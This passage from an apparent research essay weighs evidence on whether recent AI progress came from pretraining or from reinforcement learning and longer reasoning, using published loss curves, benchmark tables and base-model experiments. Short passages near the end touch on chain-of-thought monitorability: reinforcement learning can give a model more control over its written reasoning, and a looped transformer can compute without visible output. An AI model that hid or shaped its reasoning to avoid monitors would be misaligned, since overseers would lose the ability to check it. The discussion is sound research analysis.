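The argument's arithmetic is correct, but some bits are more useful than others. Most of what a model learns from ordinary text concerns wording and incidental facts, while the one bit from a mathematics problem indicates whether the model's reasoning worked. DeepSeek reported that training R1 from V3 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it reported for V3 itself. Reinforcement learning raised AIME scores greatly for that price, so it was efficient in the sense developers care about. Redwood Research likewise judged in May 2025 that extra compute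 was bringing better returns in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

Ord's second argument is that reinforcement learning needs much larger increases in compute than inference or pretraining to produce the same improvement. He compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1, one for inference compute and one for reinforcement learning. Raising inference compute a hundredfold took AIME accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, a gain typical of reasoning models. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 (100²) times the compute. Ord estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

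This would matter little until reinforcement learning cost as much as pretraining, which is also when Epoch AI expected the cheap gains to run out. On this view, the acceleration of 2024 was a one-time gain, possible because spending on reinforcement learning started low. Ord also thinks much of the benefit comes from letting models write longer answers, which developers have to pay for every time someone uses the model.

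Redwood Research argues the opposite about inference costs in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*. A higher cost per task can be sustainable if the model is doing longer tasks. Completing a task that would take a person ten hours can cost ten times as much as completing a one-hour task and be equally good value. A reader of the post proposed comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast METR's time horizon doubles. The horizon has doubled about every six and a half months, which is growth of about 3.6-fold a year. If the cost of a run at the limit of a model's ability grows more slowly than that, AI is getting cheaper relative to human work.

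Epoch AI's scores offer another check, because OpenAI sells "pro" versions that use more inference compute than the standard ones:

| Model | Standard | Pro | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The standard version gained 11.6 points between o3 and GPT-5.5, far more than any pro version added. GPT-5 also beat o3 with far fewer tokens. So OpenAI cannot have made most of its progress after o3 just by having its models write longer answers. This supports Redwood Research's view of recent progress, but it doesn't refute Ord's account of the first step, from GPT-4o to o1, in which long answers were essential.

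Ord's prediction that the gains will run out had not come true by mid-2026. OpenAI's best score on the index rose by 12.4 points between December 2024 and December 2025, from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling by only about 0.022 a year through 2025. Reinforcement learning and related methods therefore sustained rapid progress for at least a year after the initial jump. The index kept rising at a similar pace in 2026, but this is weaker evidence against his prediction, because pretraining had begun to improve quickly again.

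### Which forecasts needed these methods

A rough counterfactual starts from GPT-4.5, the best non-reasoning model in early 2025, and extends the old pace of 6 points a year:

| Level reached by | Actual date | Date at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| o3 | April 2025 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | March 2027 |

On this estimate, the new methods brought GPT-5's level of ability forward by about 19 months. The true figure could be smaller, because without reasoning models, companies would have spent more on large pretraining runs. It could also be larger, because some late non-reasoning models, possibly including GPT-4.5, had already benefited from the new methods.

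The forecasts of 2020 to 2022 about benchmark scores needed none of this. GPT-4 was already on Finnveden's trend in 2023, and Google's and DeepMind's models had beaten the forecasts in Steinhardt's contest before that. The methods made a difference to forecasts that came due from 2025:

| Forecast | Likely result without reasoning training | Method named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021: AI assistants that act for their users arrive in 2026 | Late, or much less reliable | Yes: reinforcement learning and longer running times |
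| Amodei, 2023: a model seems like an educated person for an hour, by 2025 or 2026 | Probably still right, since conversation was GPT-4.5's strength | Partly: a little reinforcement learning |
| Murati, June 2024: PhD-level ability at specific tasks in about 18 months | Probably a narrow miss | No |
| Amodei, November 2024: 90 percent on SWE-bench in about a year | A miss by much more than the actual 9 points | Yes: post-training and reasoning models |

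Murati's forecast is the hardest to judge. GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points below specialists on the GPQA science questions. By Sevilla's rule of 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, closing that gap would have taken a training run with roughly eight times the compute. The largest known run of 2025, Grok 4's, used only about two and a half times the likely compute of GPT-4.5's. Better pretraining methods might have closed the rest of the gap, but there was little time left.

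Murati mentioned only "the next generation of models". As OpenAI's chief technology officer, she presumably knew about the method behind o1-preview, which the company released three months later. An outsider who assumed the forecast meant a larger GPT-4 would have expected the right result but been mistaken about how OpenAI would achieve it.

Several defenders, including the GPT-3 team, Patel's believer and Aschenbrenner, had publicly proposed reinforcement learning before o1. The believer's plan was to reward a model's occasional successes, which is essentially how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. These defenders deserve credit for proposing the method as well as for predicting the result.

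None of these defenders forecast how much of the progress would come from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Scott promised further gains from more compute without specifying pretraining, so he could claim o3 as a success, although he had been talking about machines for training the next GPT.

The new methods probably undermined nost's forecast more than any other forecaster's. It had predicted that abstract reasoning would stay relatively weak, which would have looked fairly good if GPT-4.5's score of 11 out of 30 on the AIME had still been the best result at the end of 2025.

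## Late 2025 to December 2026: faster pretraining progress

By the autumn of 2025, developers had spent a year getting most of their gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and its makers credited both better pretraining and better post-training for the improvement. Epoch AI gives the model 154.0 on its capability index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That is 4 points more than GPT-5, released a little over three months earlier, and about the gain expected at the usual pace of 14 points a year. Google has published no training losses, so outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from pretraining.

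OpenAI seemed to be in a worse position. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o, released in May 2024. GPT-4.5 was a later and larger run, so "successful" must mean that the run led to a lasting product.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. According to the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described the base model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That November, OpenAI published figures that let readers partly check such statements.

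### OpenAI's losses and the abilities attached to them

In "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki argues that anyone who wants to understand AI progress should follow how well developers train predictors. The post gives the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model, on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. It also describes the abilities that correspond to different levels of loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main levels, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives exact values for the two newest models.

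The table also lists $e^{-L}$ for each loss $L$. A model that assigned this probability to every correct token would have a loss of $L$.

| Model or level | Loss | Equivalent probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning |
| Below this level | 0.80 | 45% | Cybersecurity and mathematics |
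| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | Open problems in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | |
| Forecast range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities" |

An increase from 40 to 47 percent compounds over a whole text because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. For 100 tokens of code, perhaps ten lines, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the real text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 did. This ratio does not show which abilities come with the improvement.

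Pachocki attached the abilities to models that OpenAI had already trained, so the match describes existing models rather than confirming a forecast. Some of the labels also fit badly. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and o3 had 0.902, yet o3 was far better at reasoning because of its training after pretraining. The systems that solved open problems in mathematics also used reinforcement learning and a great deal of inference compute, in addition to a better base model. Pachocki notes that written-out reasoning does not lower a model's loss, so the table leaves out one of the main ways OpenAI improved its models.

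### METR's two lines

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, plotted the losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. With $t$ in years and $t_b$ as the date of the break, the fit is

$$L(t) = \begin{cases} L_b + 0.022\,(t_b - t) & \text{before the break} \\ L_b - 0.156\,(t - t_b) & \text{after it} \end{cases}$$

If GPT-6.2 Astra lies on the second line, $L_b$ is about 0.88. Loss fell about seven times faster after the break. METR left the unreleased model out of the fit. Including it would have made the second line steeper, because its loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's in the same month.

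The ratio of seven is uncertain because the second line covers only nine months. METR now puts the ratio at 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The first line also averages two very different periods, a quick fall and a long standstill. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o, a year after GPT-4, had a loss of 0.904, and Don't Worry About the Vase finds little further change up to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, except in GPT-4.5. A steady fall of 0.022 a year therefore matches hardly any of the actual history. By release date, loss fell even faster between GPT-3.5 (as used in the first ChatGPT) and GPT-4 than it did in 2026. The progress in 2026 looks more like a return to the old kind than a new kind, though it has lasted longer.

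GPT-5.5, whose base model Brockman praised, had about the same loss on OpenAI's code as GPT-4.5, which the company had released over a year before. OpenAI had probably found a way to reach that loss in a model it could afford to offer widely. Most of the fall in loss in 2026 came later, between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. The table gives the values that 机器之心 reports, along with any scores it lists on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

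| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9, 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
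| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it is a better predictor than GPT-6.2 Astra.

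From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year on the company's own scale. By November its best unreleased model was 0.025 lower than Mythos Preview, a rate of 0.043 a year, but its best released model, Fable 5.2, was only 0.013 lower. Anthropic's acceleration is therefore clearest if unreleased models count, whereas OpenAI's is visible in released models alone. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026 but calls it less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's acceleration stands out less partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

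If the "wall" debated in late 2024 had been a general limit on prediction, both companies should have stopped improving for good. Anthropic's progress paused over the three Sonnet models but then resumed, so OpenAI's much longer standstill probably had more to do with OpenAI than with language models.

### Larger runs or better methods

OpenAI trained GPT-6 on more chips than any earlier model, so a larger run must explain some of the fall in its models' loss, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its run used between 4 and 21 times as much compute. Even if the true figure was only 4, which would imply the largest effect from compute, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss at the same rate per order of magnitude would take about 300 times GPT-4.5's compute. The number of chips used for GPT-6 suggests something like five times.

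GPT-4.5 may be an unfair comparison, because its team was short of some kinds of data and a smoother training run might have gained more from the same compute. But the difference between 5 and 300 is large enough to allow for a lot of error.

Anthropic's models are better evidence that methods mattered. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on the day of Kaplan's post that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under half of what GPT-4.5 probably used. Many of them had used far less, and some set records. According to Kaplan, algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its training compute is. McCandlish and Kaplan worked together on the 2020 paper that fitted loss to compute, so they had no obvious reason to play down compute's importance.

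Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the size of the final training run is a poor measure of how much compute a company has used.

"Better methods" can also mean better training text. Data mattered more than model design in Patel and Han's small experiments. But those experiments, which stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, may understate the benefit of design, because some improvements work well only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. When a developer uses such a method in its largest run yet, the gain can't be cleanly divided between size and method, because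 each increases the benefit of the other.

### A backlog of research

gw has a more ordinary explanation for the bend in OpenAI's curve. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, but its researchers went on finding improvements and the company went on buying chips. Once it had fixed its training problems, it could apply two years of findings together and then use the spare compute in several larger runs.

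The dates are consistent with this explanation. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw infers that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was GPT-6.2 Astra, or one built on the same pretraining run, and dates it to five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another after Spud. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

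A backlog is the most convincing account of OpenAI's curve. It explains why loss stayed flat for so long and then fell quickly, and why Anthropic's curve, which had a shorter standstill, bends less. It also fits Brockman's description of Spud. It is compatible with better algorithms, since a backlog consists largely of them.

Alternatively, AI may have begun to speed up pretraining research itself. Loss should fall more slowly again once a company has used up its backlog, whereas faster research would keep it falling quickly. The unreleased model of November had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so whatever was driving the fall had not run out by then.

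### Whether the measurement misleads

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. With GPT-4o, OpenAI switched from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens. If a file that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 950, a model that gives the whole file the same probability as before has a loss about 5 percent higher, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens.

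An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In this example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would have been about 0.86 in the old tokens. The switch would partly explain the apparent standstill after GPT-4, but not the drop in 2026. To produce that drop artificially, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to shorter tokens, so that the same code took about 15 percent more of them.

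Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. His objection to measuring loss on code could matter more for OpenAI than it did for Ivanov's open models, which came from many developers with different priorities. If OpenAI decided in early 2026 to use much more code in pretraining, its loss on code could fall quickly while its loss on novels hardly changed. Raschka gives the share of code in the training text as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining.

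OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small. This affects the trend less than any single value, because every model predicts the same text, so an unusually easy file makes all of them look better. The larger risk is that one company's codebase is unrepresentative. Measurement problems could explain part of the bend, but Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that they explain all of it, and Anthropic's separate data make it even less likely that they do.

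### Scores that did not speed up

If lower loss brings new abilities, benchmark scores should have risen faster when loss began falling seven times faster. According to Techkoll, METR finds no matching change in trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. The blogger nostalgebraist (nost) notes that the best scores across all companies began rising faster only once, around the arrival of reasoning models.

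In a note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich propose a reason the index could rise steadily throughout. A score depends on how well the base model predicts and how well the finished model uses a long answer, and both indexes let models write as much as they need. While loss was flat, OpenAI's models improved mostly in their use of long answers, and after that they improved mostly in prediction.

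The proposal fits the facts only if gains from longer answers slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. This is possible, since Ord had predicted that gains from reinforcement learning would shrink. A given fall in loss may also add fewer points than it used to, or the indexes may not measure what changed, because a model that solves a problem no mathematician could solve gets little extra credit on a test made of problems with known answers.

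According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's post, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written-out reasoning as their loss falls. Because the models don't write long answers, inference compute can't explain the gains, so this is cleaner evidence that better prediction brings more ability. The models had been through post-training, though, which may have helped.

Open models also support the claim. Ivanov found half of their yearly gain at constant perplexity, and the other half, a little over 6 points, came with falling perplexity.

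Loss and score are only loosely related among Anthropic's models. Its unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Still, the model with the lowest loss in the table also has the highest score, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, writes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer that lowers the loss can count on a certain level of ability, and post-training can then raise it much further. Kaplan's claim is weaker than Pachocki's list of levels, and the evidence fits it better. Kaplan adds that developers could make loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. If loss became the basis for a limit on AI development, as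 Pachocki proposes, it might become a less reliable record of progress.

### What the loss and ability claims gain

Loss kept falling, as defenders of scaling said it would. Those who denied in 2024 that there was a wall now have better evidence than they had then. OpenAI's loss was almost flat when Altman posted his denial and, apart from GPT-4.5, stayed that way for another year before falling again. Sutskever's statement that the results of larger pretraining runs had plateaued was therefore a fair description of OpenAI at the time.

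The fall in loss may not have been predictable. Nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted 0.761 by extending the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and the scaling laws wouldn't have helped much. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a power law predicts slightly smaller falls each year, so it can't explain a sevenfold acceleration by itself. A scaling law also predicts loss from compute only for a fixed set of methods, and both the compute and the methods changed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That chart, or a forecast OpenAI made before the GPT-6 run, would test whether the fall was predictable, but the company has published neither.

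The standstill counts against the strongest form of the ability claim, that abilities follow from loss. The standstill includes o1, o3 and GPT-5, which could carry out tasks 25 times longer than GPT-4 could but were hardly better at predicting OpenAI's code. The mathematical results of 2026 fit the claim, since they came as loss dropped below 0.8. But reinforcement learning continued to improve over the same months, and nobody has published what the new base models can do without it.

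### Pachocki's forecasts

Pachocki made two forecasts that nobody can score yet. He said an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, like the one AI had already brought about in mathematics. He also said people should expect further transformative capabilities as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At a loss of 0.693, a model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

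If OpenAI continues from its unreleased model at METR's faster pace, it will reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 in March. At the pace before 2026, it would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2028 and 0.68 in the spring of 2029. Because these dates are so far apart, forecasters should be able to tell fairly soon whether the company was working through a backlog.

Scoring the forecasts will be harder. "Conceivably" allows for almost any outcome in 2027, and the forecast about the range has a number but no named ability, so people could argue about whether a new model counts as transformative. Developers may also choose to delay. Pachocki wants them to agree on limits to cross only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough, and on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If OpenAI stops at 0.70 on purpose,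 the forecast about lower losses will not have been tested.

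## Whether pretraining alone was ever tested

The sufficiency claim is about base models, so the direct test is to train a very large one and see what it can do. But companies have rarely sold base models as products. OpenAI's first interface for GPT-3, in 2020, gave developers the base model. The best-known models since then have all had further training.

### What each model had after pretraining

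| Model | Year | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Written demonstrations, then RLHF |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | The same methods, aimed at conversation |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | RLHF |
| Claude 1 | 2023 | Reinforcement learning from an AI's feedback |
| o1 and o3 | 2024 to 2025 | Large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Fine-tuning on readable solutions, alternating with reinforcement learning |
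| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Instruction tuning and RLHF, partly with data from smaller models |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Four stages, including reinforcement learning on checkable answers and then on about 20 kinds of task |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Reasoning training, in amounts OpenAI has not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Reinforcement learning and alignment training, in amounts OpenAI has not published |

The entry for Qwen3, a family of open models from China, comes from *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, which includes a guess that training on problems with checkable answers took most of the post-training compute. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes R1's sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as common practice for reasoning models.

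GPT-4 came closest to a direct test of pretraining alone. Its base model matched the finished model on multiple-choice exams but completed a quarter as many tasks in METR's tests of autonomous work. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4.5 or GPT-6, which came from much larger training runs.

### Why base models are hard to test

A base model's score depends on whether the prompt makes a good answer the natural continuation. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They gave 1,000 requests to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and had OpenAI's models grade the answers from 1 to 5. The model averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 when the prompt included a short description of a helpful assistant and three example answers. Its grade for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.78 to 4.65, although three examples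 can't have taught it many facts.

The best prompt also varies with the task. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, finds that longer worked examples generally raise scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On harder problems, examples can make the model's reasoning too short, so its developers gave it no examples and let it make many attempts.

Poor prompting makes pretraining look weaker than it is, but recent pretraining text can make it look stronger, because it contains instructions and worked reasoning, often written by other models. The AliceAI developers evaluated their base model after what they call a reasoning stage. A model trained by next-token prediction on thousands of solutions from a reasoning model is still being pretrained, by the usual definition, but reinforcement learning helped produce those solutions. Gwern's 2020 forecasts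 were about training on text written by people, so a recent base model is a poor test of them.

### How little tuning a base model needs

One indirect test is to do as little post-training as possible and evaluate the result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models, and rated LIMA's answer as equally good or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 46 percent against Claude and 65 percent against an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

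Zhou and colleagues took this as support for the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning only teaches it which format to answer in.

Lin and colleagues went further and changed no parameters. Their three-example prompt, URIAL, gave Llama 2 a slightly higher average score than Meta's chat version of the same model, which scored 4.67. The difference was larger with Mistral-7B, 4.63 against 4.44. But on the smallest Llama 2, Meta's chat version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33, so the method seems to need a good base model.

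The same paper also checked how a small Llama 2 base model ranked each token in answers written by its chat version. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank".

These experiments show that a base model already has most of what it needs for ordinary conversation. They provide little evidence about hard reasoning, because the graders judged qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. The open models were weak at mathematics and coding, with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say that those subjects, and work as an agent, may still require tuning. The LIMA comparison also dates from April 2023, well before developers trained models to reason at length.

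### Many attempts by a base model

For mathematics, researchers have asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model never could. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both versions many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

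$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts will almost always fail on a single try, but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries.

The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Versions trained with reinforcement learning did much better on one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but had reduced the variety in its attempts that occasionally solved others.

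Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. The researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers to school mathematics problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

The experiment's coding and vision tests started from instruction-tuned models, so only the mathematics results concern pretraining alone. The training runs were also small, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

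A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is also less useful in practice than one that solves it reliably, because someone has to pick out the right answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that automatically, but a person asking for legal advice cannot.

### Better sampling from the same model

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get reliable single answers from base models without further training or an outside checker. Their method samples whole answers in proportion to $p^4$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives an answer. This makes likely answers much more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

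This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.40, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.20 each, for a combined 0.60. Lowering the temperature by a factor of four picks the second opening about 84 percent of the time, whereas sampling whole answers in proportion to $p^4$ picks the first about 84 percent of the time. The method can therefore avoid a first step that looks promising but leads only to mediocre solutions.

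Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and usually keeping the version the model finds more likely. It takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. They compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, starting from a base model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
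|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Whole-answer sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, lowering the base model's sampling temperature recovered two-thirds of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning. A comparison that doesn't choose the base model's temperature carefully will therefore overstate the gain from reinforcement learning. However, the trained model's answers averaged only 671 tokens, compared with about 9,000 for R1-Zero, so this test covered only a mild form of reinforcement learning.

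*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on harder problems, tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 120 problems from the AIME contest. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on one attempt from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Whole-answer sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME, though it still helped a little on MATH-500.

Zhang and colleagues then generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35 percent. They cite other work that traces this cue to Qwen3's training data, so the base model had probably already been trained on a good deal of reasoning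 in that style.

This weakens one of URIAL's arguments. Two models can agree on 96 percent of tokens, and one can still solve twice as many problems as the other, because an early difference changes everything written after it. The borrowed tokens nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers.

### Evidence that training can add something

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports Yue's result on easy problems but also qualifies it. It identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the right format. But after 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when the marking ignored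 format, which the paper describes as a modest genuine gain in reasoning.

Patel's believer had expected a model to build on its own successes as training went on. ProRL, a 2025 project, is the example usually cited against Yue and colleagues. It reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that its starting model could not.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the problems that a model fails on every attempt and therefore learns nothing from. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across five starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

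The teacher model may explain why the limit moved. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions can outperform its base model at every number of attempts. Several of Cai's starting models had also been through post-training, so the result is better evidence that post-training can add abilities than that reinforcement learning can do so on its own.

### Reasoning without written steps

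Another approach is to take away the extra inference compute by making the model answer at once, so that its score depends on what it can work out internally. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a written chain of reasoning gets around this limit, because the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back as input to the next step.

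The ability to reason without written steps seems to follow pretraining closely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that lower base-model perplexity improves this ability, as do some changes in architecture. The study mainly discusses reinforcement learning as something that can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning.

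The finished models had been through post-training, so this isn't quite a test of base models. Architecture also complicates the test. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, using more computation per token. If so, part of its improvement at answering immediately could come from extra computation that doesn't appear in its output.

By this measure, pretraining had increased what models could do without writing out their reasoning, but not nearly enough to make long reasoning unnecessary. Hashim notes that even the leading models of 2026 could not solve a complex problem in one go.

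### Drawing out or adding

Pachocki favors the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities built in pretraining. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalls results from mid-2023 that convinced his team they could scale up reasoning training, and describes this as "unlocking" pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds theoretical support, citing a proof that a common family of reinforcement learning methods can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

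The opposing view is that training adds something the base model lacks. Its best support comes from long tasks, which most of these experiments leave out. Suppose a task requires 100 correct decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 90 percent of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 percent per decision, the model will succeed 37 percent of the time. In one sense, training only made the model more reliable at decisions it could already make, but nobody would have said that the base model could do the task. If the task required 1,000 decisions, nobody could sample the base model enough times to expect a success.

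The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts should count. A language model gives almost any text a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would count as already able to do almost anything. For short mathematics problems and a few hundred attempts, the evidence favors the view that later training draws out abilities the pretrained model already had. For work that takes a person days, it makes little practical difference whether later training draws out an ability or adds one, because being able to do such work mostly means getting many steps right reliably.

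Whether reinforcement learning adds something new or only makes a model more reliable doesn't settle whether pretraining alone is sufficient. Even if it only improves reliability, developers still needed it at the scale they had reached. Even if it adds something new, a much larger pretraining run might have added the same thing. GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3 at many tasks before it had any reinforcement learning.

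### A fair test

An experiment to separate these possibilities would need to control the text, the size of the run and the effort spent on getting good answers:

1. **Text.** Pretrain one series of models on text written by people, without collections of instructions or worked solutions made for training models. Pretrain a second series on the mixture developers use now.
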